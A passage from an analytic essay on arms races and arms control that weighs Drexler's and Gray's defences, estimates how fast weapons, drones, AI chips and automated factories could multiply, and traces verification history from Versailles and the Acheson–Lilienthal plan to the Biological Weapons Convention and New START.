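Drexler, whose idea of the assembler Gubrud drew on, had already predicted in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that the first state with assemblers would be able to build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. He did not think a worldwide ban would stop everyone, so he wanted a cooperating group of democracies to develop the technology first and use their lead to build defences before dangerous machines became common.

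He called these defences "active shields", meaning systems with built-in limits that keep anyone from using them to attack. A shield against hostile replicators might work like an immune system, with tiny machines that patrol an area and destroy intruders. The leading states could then protect themselves without conquering anyone, and other countries would have less reason to fear them.

Gray also wanted defences, although he meant ordinary missile interceptors. He argued that nobody knows for certain what will deter a foreign leader, so deterrence may fail and a government ought to save as many of its people as it can. He also thought the Soviets would not believe an American promise to fight a nuclear war for allies if the United States could not survive one. Even an imperfect defence would help, in his view, because an attacker could not be sure which of its missiles would get through.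 Dodge adds that Ukraine and Israel have shown how valuable missile defences are to a country under attack.

The difference between Gray's defences and Drexler's matters a great deal to the rival. Suppose a country can stop 95% of incoming warheads. If its rival fires 400, about 20 arrive, which would be a catastrophe. But if the country attacks first and destroys 360 of the rival's warheads on the ground, only two of the remaining 40 get through. A defence that would fail against a full attack might therefore work well after a first strike, so the rival has good reason to fear it.

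Drexler's built-in limits are meant to solve this problem, but the rival has to believe in them. A machine that can find and destroy hostile devices in the sea could presumably also find a submarine, and the limit that prevents this may be a few lines of software. Inspectors can check Altmann's size limits by measuring a device, but they could not check a software limit that way. The leading states would have to open their most advanced defences to inspection, which a policy of keeping a lead was supposed to avoid.

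They could instead share the shield. Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence when he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986. Gorbachev did not believe him and pointed out that the United States would not even share equipment for oil wells or dairies.

Drexler has since paid more attention to verification. His essay *Security Without Dystopia* suggests that AI could help people learn what they need to know about a danger without exposing everything else. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* takes up his older idea as "multipolar active shields". Several powers running shields would frighten each other less than one power with a monopoly would frighten the rest, but they would no longer be relying on anyone's lead.

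### Whether defence gains as both sides build more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, partly answers Altmann's doubts about active shields. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both attacker and defender helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In a ground war, a small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader can look for a gap. If both armies grow, the invader may at first be better able to exploit the gaps. But once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border, further growth on both sides favours the defender.

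A simplified version of their argument about cyberattacks, with invented numbers, shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender each find each flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender does not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. This is about 9% when both sides search poorly and *p* is 1%, rises to 94% when *p* is 50%, and falls back to 9% when *p* is 99%.

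Two rivals whose factories and AI systems improve quickly might therefore pass through a dangerous period and come out safer. This is the best theoretical support for Drexler's plan, since a leading group could hope to get through that period before anyone could attack it.

However, the favourable result depends on the two sides staying equally good at finding flaws. If one side finds 99% of flaws and the other 90%, there is about a 9% chance that the leader's software has a flaw the rival can use, but a 65% chance that the rival's software has one the leader can use. Only the leader is then well defended, so the rival will hardly feel reassured.

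The pattern also depends on having a limited border to guard or a limited number of flaws to repair. Gubrud's two fleets share an ocean with no border between them, and he expected the advantage of striking first to increase as the fleets grew. Nuclear weapons are a hard case for a different reason, because even one that gets through may do the defender terrible harm.

### How long a lead lasts

Gubrud thought the United States could get at most a few years ahead in developing assemblers. A two-year lead gives a fourfold advantage if capacity doubles every year, but more than a thousandfold if it doubles every ten weeks. So people who favour keeping a lead can reasonably say that a few years might be plenty.

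The rival can make the same calculation and will not spend those years waiting. It can try to steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can withstand the most determined efforts of a powerful state. They doubt companies could reach the top levels within a few months. A rival that cannot steal a model can still copy some of its abilities by training its own system on the model's answers.

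Self-replicating machines might be even harder to protect from theft, since a thief would need only one working sample to make more. If assemblers doubled every 10,000 seconds and had enough materials, a stolen microgram could grow to a thousand tonnes in less than six days.

The rival might also turn to sabotage, or attack while it still can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country would be especially tempted to start a preventive war if the leader could not credibly promise not to dominate it. The leader's AI might also help find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or appear to, which would pressure the rival to keep its nuclear forces ready for immediate launch.

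They also question whether being first would bring dominance. The case for racing assumes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology large enough to take control of the world. But a one-step lead in AI may never give a country that advantage. It might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and it would also have to turn its better AI into large numbers of drones and other weapons, which takes time if robots improve slowly.

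Supporters of racing can answer that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule this out, but they point out that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result, in which case the leading government could not use its advantage.

### Whether restraint changes what the rival does

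Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the dispute as a game between two countries. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, first as a supporter of racing would see it and then after each of their two main objections. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for the country | Case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner dominates |
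|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, the country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In the last version, it gains nothing by racing if its rival does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers, racing is still better than restraint if the rival races, and no worse if the rival does not.

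Their argument therefore also depends on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability *r* if the country races and *s* if it does not. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*r* on average and restraint 3 − 3*s*, so restraint is better when *s* is less than two-thirds of *r*. If the rival is 90% likely to race against a racing opponent, restraint is better only if it lowers that probability below 60%. Different payoffs would give a different threshold.

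Gray's followers think restraint would make little difference. Dodge says the United States delayed modernising its nuclear forces after the Cold War and stopped nuclear testing in the 1990s, and that none of its adversaries did the same. On the other side, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was then racing to build human-level AI. They fear that the United States could start a race by announcing that one had already begun. But a government could not safely rely on that finding for long, since its rival might change course at any time.

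The history of nuclear testing is less one-sided than Dodge suggests. The informal pause that Schelling admired in 1960 ended the next year, when the Soviets resumed testing. But Moscow's last announced nuclear test was in 1990 and China's was in 1996, so the later restraint was at least partly mutual. Outsiders can also detect a large underground test, because it shows up on seismometers around the world. A country that holds back from an AI race has no equally simple way to see whether its rival is holding back too.

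## How fast weapons production can grow

The case for keeping a lead and Gubrud's case against armed peace both depend on how fast production can grow. Gubrud supposed that assemblers might double in fifteen minutes, whereas the fastest wartime industries of the twentieth century took more than five months to double.

Most sources give growth as a multiple per year. Output that grows by a factor of *m* each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *m* months. For example, output that triples each year doubles about every seven and a half months.

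### Wartime surges

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which sudden demand forced manufacturers to expand. The Second World War sped up the growth of American fighter aircraft production from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, doubling output every eight months. American tank production reached 4.47-fold growth a year, doubling every five and a half months. Soviet tank production reached only 1.91-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

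Car factories switched to military vehicles, and production grew for years until demand disappeared. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster than tank production, at 4.65-fold a year, because the United States started with almost none. Building the industry still took four years, even with government funding and the urgency of war.

A surge of this kind comes from converting civilian factories, such as car plants, to make weapons, so it is limited by how much industry can be converted. Suppose a country raises the share of its industry devoted to weapons from 1% to 50%. Weapons output rises fiftyfold. That is between five and six doublings, which take just under three years at six months each. After that, weapons output can grow only as fast as industry as a whole, because weapons plants do not build more weapons plants.

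Growth of the American nuclear stockpile slowed in a similar way. The United States had a handful of bombs at the end of 1945 and about 18,000 in 1960, so the stockpile doubled every 14 or 15 months on average. It did not double again in the next seven years. Only a rough average is possible for the Soviet Union. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* puts the peak of the world's stockpiles at close to 50,000 weapons in the mid-1980s. If about half of those were Soviet, the Soviet stockpile doubled roughly every two and a half years after the first test in 1949, and no doubt faster at the beginning. Both superpowers still had the factories to build more weapons, but by Gubrud's account they had no reason to.

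In a more recent case, Denain and Rivière found that American and European production of artillery shells was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 16 months. A shell is a simple object, but making it takes heavy machinery for the steel body and a chemical plant for the explosive, and a small workshop can't replace either.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

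People improvise small drones. The most numerous type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using video from its camera. FPV drones were easier for Ukraine to make than artillery ammunition. According to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), they appeared at the front in 2023 because Ukraine was short of that ammunition. By the Ukrainian government's count, they now cause about 60% of Russian losses.

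Ukrainian drone makers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the full-scale invasion, partly because they had little experience of mass-producing drones, according to the Polish research centre OSW (2025). By 2023 they were profitable, helped by state grants and military orders.

Ukraine's defence minister said that the army would receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). That is a doubling time of about nine months, close to that of the American fighters. Denain and Rivière put worldwide growth in FPV drones at only 1.32-fold a year, or 30 months per doubling, so one country at war can expand production much faster than the world as a whole.

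Ukraine's total drone production is in dispute. Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026) reports that the defence ministry claimed more than 4 million drones of all kinds in 2025 and planned more than 7 million for 2026, a rate that would double production in 15 months. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* agree on the 4 million but expect only 5 or 6 million in 2026, so doubling would take 21 months at best. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) gives a figure of 8 or 9 million for FPV drones alone, but its only source for this is a soldier who is a former member of parliament.

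Some of the larger growth figures measure something other than production. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) gives figures for drones ordered and received by the ministry's procurement agency. The agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Deliveries to one agency can grow faster than total production if the agency starts buying drones that previously went to other customers.

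Other figures refer to what the factories could make. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine counts more than 160 companies with a combined capacity of over 8 million FPV drones a year. President Zelensky has said that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, but TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* presents this as capacity. In October 2025 the defence minister said that Ukraine could make 20 million in 2026 if its partners helped to pay, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine plans to build 20 million drones in 2026*. If these claims are roughly right, money limits Ukrainian output more than factory capacity does.

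The supply of parts also limits production. The Ukrainian government says that its companies now make their own components, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* describes China as still a critical supplier. Testing seems to hold Ukraine back less. UA.News reports that the ministry certified 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day. But a country at peace could not find out within days whether a design works in combat, as Ukraine can by using it against the Russian army.

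TechRadar reports that Ukrainian intelligence estimates Russia's output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. The estimate comes from Russia's enemy, and a single range doesn't show how fast output is growing.

Idle capacity like Ukraine's matters for a low-armament peace because it gives the country that starts production first a large but temporary relative advantage. Suppose two countries each have idle factories that could make 8 million drones a year, or about 670,000 a month. If one starts a month early, it has 670,000 drones when its rival has none. A month later it has twice as many as its rival, and by the end of the year the ratio is only 12 to 11. With self-replicating production, the ratio would stay constant as both stockpiles grew. Two lightly armed countries could therefore face something like Gubrud's problem for a few months even without self-replicating machines.

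### AI chips and the programs they run

AI computing has grown about as fast in peacetime as these industries did in wartime. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It adds that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and may still be slowing. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

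The total stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that by January 2026 it was equivalent to more than 15 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the usual uncertainty in these estimates at about a factor of 1.5 either way. The estimates also include chips that customers have received but not yet switched on. If these errors were a constant proportion of the stock, they would change its estimated size but not its doubling time.

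An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of very fast memory and packaging to join them. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. So memory and packaging were the bottleneck. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, a pace not much slower than the growth in chips.

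Some of this growth resembles the conversion of car plants, because AI chips use only 12% of advanced silicon. If they took all of it, leaving none for phones and ordinary computers, their output could rise about eightfold, or three doublings, before anyone had to build more silicon plants. Better designs could raise the limit further, since each new generation of chips does more with the same silicon. Output can't rise immediately, though, because the silicon for a chip goes through the factory about 16 weeks before the chip ships.

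Software spreads much faster because copying a program doesn't require a factory. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, had recently been doubling about every month. But every copy needs a chip to run on, so use cannot keep growing at that rate for long unless each chip does more work. This is happening to some extent. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

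The speed of copying software affects a military balance most when the hardware already exists. A country with a million drones might give all of them a better targeting program in a day. This could make its forces twice as effective without any new production. Gubrud's force ratios are based on the number of machines, so they leave out such gains. However, software alone cannot increase the number of drones.

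### Factories that build factories

Wartime surges in weapons production end because the rest of the economy cannot keep supplying factories and workers. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, that limit would disappear. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, is named after this possibility.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots could replace every worker. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If the economy put everything it made into its own expansion, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

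Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. More factories would be useless to them without more people to work in them. If robots could do the work, growth would instead be limited by how long machines take to reproduce themselves. If a set of machines takes *P* months to make a complete copy of itself, including the power and materials, and every new machine goes to work at once, the stock doubles every 0.69 × *P* months. To double in one year, industry would therefore have to reproduce itself in about 17 months.

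Binder did not account for new technology, and he thinks the true rate is probably higher. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from the same series, considers leaving out equipment that exists only for human workers, bringing average plants up to the standard of the best, and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It also notes that construction delays matter more as growth gets faster.

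The time needed to build factories limits how fast production can grow, even if machines become much more productive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock of machines would double in 12 months if new factories could open instantly. If each factory takes six months to build, doubling takes about 16 months. If the machines were ten times as productive, their number would double in about five weeks without the delay, but in nearly four months with it. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory actually takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries.

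Growth would also start more slowly than Binder's yearly doubling suggests, because today's economy has few robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Binder thinks the doubling time would be closer to two years without fossil fuels. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to build its successor, which sets a minimum doubling time regardless of how clever the robots are.

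Robots need parts that few companies make. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust this rate because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The current supply of precision joint gears would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, though they think gear makers could increase output ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged. Drones need fewer specialised parts. After three years of extreme demand, the world might make 100 to 200 million drones a year without hitting hard limits, but a billion would be difficult. These estimates assume that human engineers and workers are still in charge.

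Forethought also expects growth to accelerate. It thinks the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubles after every doubling, the next takes six months, then three months, and the whole series would finish within two years. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, the series would take ten years.

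Some physical limit would intervene before then. Cutting the doubling time from one year to 10,000 seconds requires the growth rate to double between 11 and 12 times. On the faster assumption, the number of robots grows a few thousandfold, which is at least conceivable. On the slower one, their number has to double 58 times, and the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 would become a mass about three times that of the Moon. Whether robots could ever reach Gubrud's speeds by gradual improvement therefore depends heavily on how much growth speeds up each time their number doubles, and nobody has measured that for robots.

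The main weakness of Binder's estimate is its assumption that machines will be able to run factories such as steelworks without people. His tables are good evidence of how much steel and electricity an industry needs, but they don't support this assumption. He replies that a few jobs left to humans would not matter at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

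### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler estimated much faster growth. In his book *Nanosystems* (1992), he proposed production systems that could double their capital in under 10,000 seconds. He thought they could also assemble a one-kilogram object in that time. A factory weighing about a kilogram could therefore copy itself in less than three hours.

*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 paper by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a "nanofactory", a machine the size of a desktop or larger that would build products from simple molecules according to a data file. Unlike Gubrud's advanced assemblers, it would stay in one place and need a supply of suitable materials. GiveWell thought the most worrying products might be new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium.

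It found no scientific consensus that such a machine is possible. The US National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific technical error in Drexler's calculations, but said that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems. The doubling time depends on all three. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence for the machines in peer-reviewed literature, though GiveWell suspected that the Society was criticising Drexler's older idea of small mobile assemblers.

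The scientists GiveWell interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given enough money and agreement on the route. The others expected it to take longer. Drexler and Phoenix's forecast assumed a serious effort, and GiveWell found no focused programme to build it, so the decade that has passed since then is weak evidence against them.

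GiveWell called its review shallow and did not try to settle the technical dispute. For Gubrud's argument, this means the under-three-hour doubling time is a design goal that nobody has refuted or tested.

### What would bring production into Gubrud's range

| Case | Doubling time | What limited growth, or would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| American tanks, Second World War | 5½ months | Factories available for conversion, and later demand |
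| American fighters, Second World War | 8 months | Factories available for conversion, and later demand |
| American nuclear stockpile, 1945–1960 | 14 to 15 months on average | No use for many more weapons |
| Soviet nuclear stockpile, 1949 to mid-1980s | About 2½ years on average | No use for many more weapons |
| American and European shells since 2022 | 16 months | Heavy machinery and explosives |
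| Ukrainian FPV drones received, 2024–2025 | 9 months | Money and imported parts |
| All Ukrainian drones, 2025–2026 | 15 months (official plan), 21 or more (independent estimate) | Money and imported parts |
| AI computing power sold since 2024 | 9 months | Memory and packaging |
| Fully automated economy (projected) | 1 to 2 years | Machine tools, energy and construction time |
| Molecular manufacturing (projected) | Under 2 hours 47 minutes | Unproven technology, then materials and energy |

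Only the last row comes close to the conditions Gubrud describes. At the fastest measured rate, a month's head start gives an advantage of about 13%. For a week's head start to give a two-to-one advantage, factories would have to double in a week, which is about fifty times faster than Binder's estimate.

In Binder's automated economy, a two-year lead would still give a country a large advantage, but its rival would have months or years to notice, unlike the countries Gubrud describes. Idle factories are the more immediate worry, because a country could start them without waiting for new technology.

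A sudden jump in the number of weapons would not show that production had become self-replicating, because weapons can multiply in a surge while the supply of electricity hardly changes. Ukraine's procurement agency, for example, ordered 5.5 times as many drones in a year without self-replicating factories. Better evidence would be electricity, machine tools, robots and chips all beginning to double together, and continuing to double after there was no civilian industry left to convert.

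The speed would matter as much as the pattern. To double in a week, a factory and all its suppliers would have to reproduce themselves in about ten days. Tesla's Shanghai car plant, one of the quickest that Denain and Rivière found, took eight months to go from the start of construction to its first trial cars. A robot factory that built its own successor in a few weeks, using equipment and power from other automated plants, would be good evidence that the gap between eight months and ten days was closing.

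For molecular manufacturing, the sign would be a machine that makes a working copy of itself from simple chemicals, and a copy that can do the same. GiveWell's interviewees thought that a dangerous advance was very unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government had developed it in secret. Even after such a demonstration, whether anyone could build an arsenal in a day would depend on how quickly a kilogram of the machines could double, and whether a thousand tonnes could double just as quickly.

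## Why smaller arsenals need closer inspection

Even if factories never become as fast as Gubrud feared, a small secret stock of weapons can matter a great deal when the permitted stock is also small. Peace between equal powers with small arsenals probably needs strong verification, unless each side also has a retaliatory force that hidden weapons could not threaten, or the weapons are so useless that nobody wants to cheat.

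Suppose one of two rivals secretly keeps ten more weapons than a treaty allows. If the treaty allows 1,000 each, the cheat has 1% more than its rival. If it allows ten, the cheat has twice as many, and if it allows none, the cheat has a monopoly.

The inspectors' job also gets harder as the limit falls. Suppose, for illustration, that both sides can tolerate a hidden stock smaller than 10% of the limit, but want a 95% chance of discovering a larger one. Inspectors only have to find one hidden weapon to prove cheating. If they find each one independently with probability *d*, their chance of finding at least one of *h* hidden weapons is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*h*. The last column of the table gives the value of *d* they need.

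| Weapons allowed | Advantage from ten hidden weapons | Smallest hidden stock that matters | Needed chance of finding each weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 26% |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 95% |
| 0 | Monopoly | 1 | 95% |

The calculation overstates the inspectors' chances when arsenals are large, because a cheating state could put all 100 weapons in one tunnel, leaving inspectors one place to find instead of 100. But a large secret force also needs more crews, guards and spare parts, which are harder to hide than the weapons.

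An inspection that finds nothing may not reassure anyone much. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* points out that evidence can never prove complete compliance with an arms agreement, and the same is true of hidden AI chips. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has hidden ten weapons, and an inspection that would discover them half the time finds nothing. The government should still put the chance at 33%. Five such inspections in a row would bring it down to 3%. A government with 1,000 weapons of its own could stop worrying after the first, but one with none might want all five.

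The Stimson Center (1997) accepted that no inspectors could confirm that every state had given up its last nuclear weapon. It thought inspectors could still reduce the uncertainty enough for governments to tolerate what remained, as they have had to do under every arms agreement.

### Wiesner's curve

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the White House on science, wrote in an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that more extensive inspection would let two countries safely reduce their forces to lower levels. Strategists later drew this general relationship as a curve and named it after him. The curve plots the amount of inspection required against the level of arms. The requirement is low when arsenals are large and rises as they approach zero, as in the last column of the table.

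Like Schelling, Wiesner thought that a cheating country would need a large secret force to destroy many well-protected missiles. Inspectors can therefore check a random sample of places. If many missiles are hidden, the inspectors need only a good chance of finding one or two.

Wiesner's main worry was the nuclear material that both superpowers had already made. He reported an estimate that inspectors relying on physical evidence alone would be uncertain about past production by 50 to 500 large weapons. If each side may keep 1,000 weapons, that uncertainty is 5% to 50% of the limit. If each may keep 100, the hidden stock could be from half the limit to five times the limit. He therefore wanted both sides to keep a small nuclear force at least until they trusted the inspectors.

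Wiesner also hoped this relationship between arsenal size and inspection would make a deal easier. The Soviets did not want inspectors all over the country while they still had weapons to protect, and the Americans did not want to disarm without inspectors. Wiesner suggested starting with modest cuts and modest inspection, then increasing both. He borrowed a method from the lawyer Louis Sohn, in which inspectors would search a country one region at a time and choose each region unpredictably. If a cheat had hidden missiles in five of ten regions, the first search would have a 50% chance of covering one of those five, compared with 10% if the missiles were all in one region. The method is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating early, when arsenals are still large and only large-scale cheating matters.

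Wiesner thought the difficulty of inspection depended on the type of weapon and the speed of the threat, as well as the level of arms. He expected ships to be easier to control than aircraft, and aircraft easier than missiles. In 1958 Western delegates at Geneva proposed a system to warn of surprise attack without limiting any weapons. It needed constant observation at many sites and extremely fast communications, because a missile arrives so soon after launch. Wiesner thought that inspecting a completely disarmed world would probably take no more people than this system, since inspectors would have days, weeks or months to react.

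Acton (2011) argues that the size of an arsenal has little bearing on many of the dangers associated with small ones. He cites the superpowers, which had small arsenals early in the Cold War, and China, France and Britain, which kept them for much longer. Nobody inspected these arsenals, but none of the countries had promised to stay at a fixed number that a rival was relying on. The examples are therefore better evidence on whether a small nuclear force can deter than on whether a low limit can survive cheating.

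In *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, Reppy and Kelleher (2017) suggest that "low" could mean 500 deployed weapons each for the United States and Russia. At that level, each could still destroy the other. Below it, missile defences could make the balance unstable, according to the physicist George Lewis, whom they cite. A country that expects 50 of its warheads to survive an attack has to worry about 50 secret interceptors, while one that expects 1,000 to survive does not. The other nuclear states also become more important, since most of them had between 100 and 300 weapons. At low numbers, inspectors would therefore have to check more kinds of weapon in more countries and search each place more carefully.

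### Germany after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 long-serving volunteers and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Inspectors from the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission had wide access, and the German government had to supply them with documents and guides, but this access did not lead to enforcement. The commission oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. However, its officers usually had to work through German liaison officers, who could warn a barracks or factory before a visit.

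The National Institute for Public Policy (2018) treats Germany's violations from 1919 to 1935 as an undisputed case of cheating. The army kept its banned general staff under another name, hid weapons and trained extra men. It also moved some of its most important work abroad. German engineers designed submarines in the Netherlands, and German pilots and tank crews trained in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to go.

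In a general inspection in late 1924, the commission's inspectors found enough violations for the Allies to delay their withdrawal from the Cologne area. But the commission left Germany in early 1927, and Hitler announced open rearmament in 1935.

Germany's hidden rifles and extra men were little danger to France in the 1920s, because France had a much larger army. If France had also been limited to 100,000 men, a few tens of thousands of secretly trained Germans would have been a serious problem. The limits applied to only one side, so the case is a poor model for an agreement between equals. But it does suggest that inspectors are better at finding weapons than at controlling the ability to build them again. Staff officers, trained pilots and submarine designs did more for Germany's later rearmament than the hidden weapons did.

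### The plan to own the atom

The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, concluded that inspection alone could not keep every country at zero atomic bombs. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so if countries owned them, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. The report also doubted that able scientists would accept a career as policemen. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon know less than the people they were checking.

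They therefore proposed that an international authority own all the dangerous facilities, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries could still run safer ones, such as small research reactors. Any national uranium enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would have much less to prove than if they had to judge how each plant was used. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, everyone would know at once, and the government would still need time to produce bombs.

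Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States would give up national control in stages, but only after the authority was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko of the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up methods of checking the ban afterwards. *The politics of verification* quotes a later Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, who compared the Americans to people arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The pamphlet *Arms Inspection* sums up the two positions as "no more control than there is disarmament" and "no more disarmament than there is control".

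Neither side gave way. The Americans kept their bombs and the Soviets secretly built their own, which they first tested in August 1949. A month before the test, American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date. Nobody tried international ownership, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But the surprise supports the report's view that, when arsenals are at zero, outsiders cannot count on noticing a country's first few bombs in time.

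The idea of an authority owning all dangerous plants would be hard to apply to automated factories. The 1946 report could separate dangerous plants from safe ones because making bomb material takes unusual equipment. An authority could conceivably own the world's few advanced chip factories in the same way. But if almost any robot factory could make weapons, the authority would have to own most of industry.

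### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also set the limit at zero, but it gave nobody a right to inspect. Members may keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, such as vaccine research, in types and amounts that those purposes justify. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

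The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Wiesner had wanted inspectors to question key staff and offer rewards for information, which he called "psychological inspection".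 In this case one informant revealed more than outside observers had learned in 17 years.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Perkovich's *No Losers* lists the convention among the agreements that Russia has not fully obeyed.

The Soviet programme shows how large a secret effort can become when nobody has the right to inspect it. It did not upset the balance between the superpowers, because the United States could still retaliate with thousands of nuclear weapons. American leaders accepted a ban without inspectors partly because they thought they could do without germ weapons. Two countries with few weapons of any kind would have no such arsenal to fall back on if one of them cheated.

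By Wiesner's reasoning, treaties that allow no weapons should have the strictest inspection, but governments have not always followed it. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100. It gave the most weight to the number of checks and how much inspectors could see, then to whether inspections happened automatically and how much of a weapon's life they covered. The Biological Weapons Convention, a total ban, scored 18.82, while New START, which allowed each side more than a thousand nuclear warheads, scored 56.84.

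Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted strict checks on the other and were strong enough to insist on them. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between two equals. But the scores rate the rules that governments accepted, and the weaker rules may have been inadequate for their purpose, so the scores do little to test Wiesner's claim about how much inspection a given limit needs.

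Governments may also demand inspection because they do not want a treaty. SIPRI quotes Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the missile talks of around 1970, whom President Nixon had told to insist on inspectors if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets were very unlikely to agree.

### New START and what it left uncounted

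New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed their weapons. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year at short notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Edward Warner, who represented the American defence secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate that the inspections would deter cheating because each side would know that the other could uncover discrepancies.

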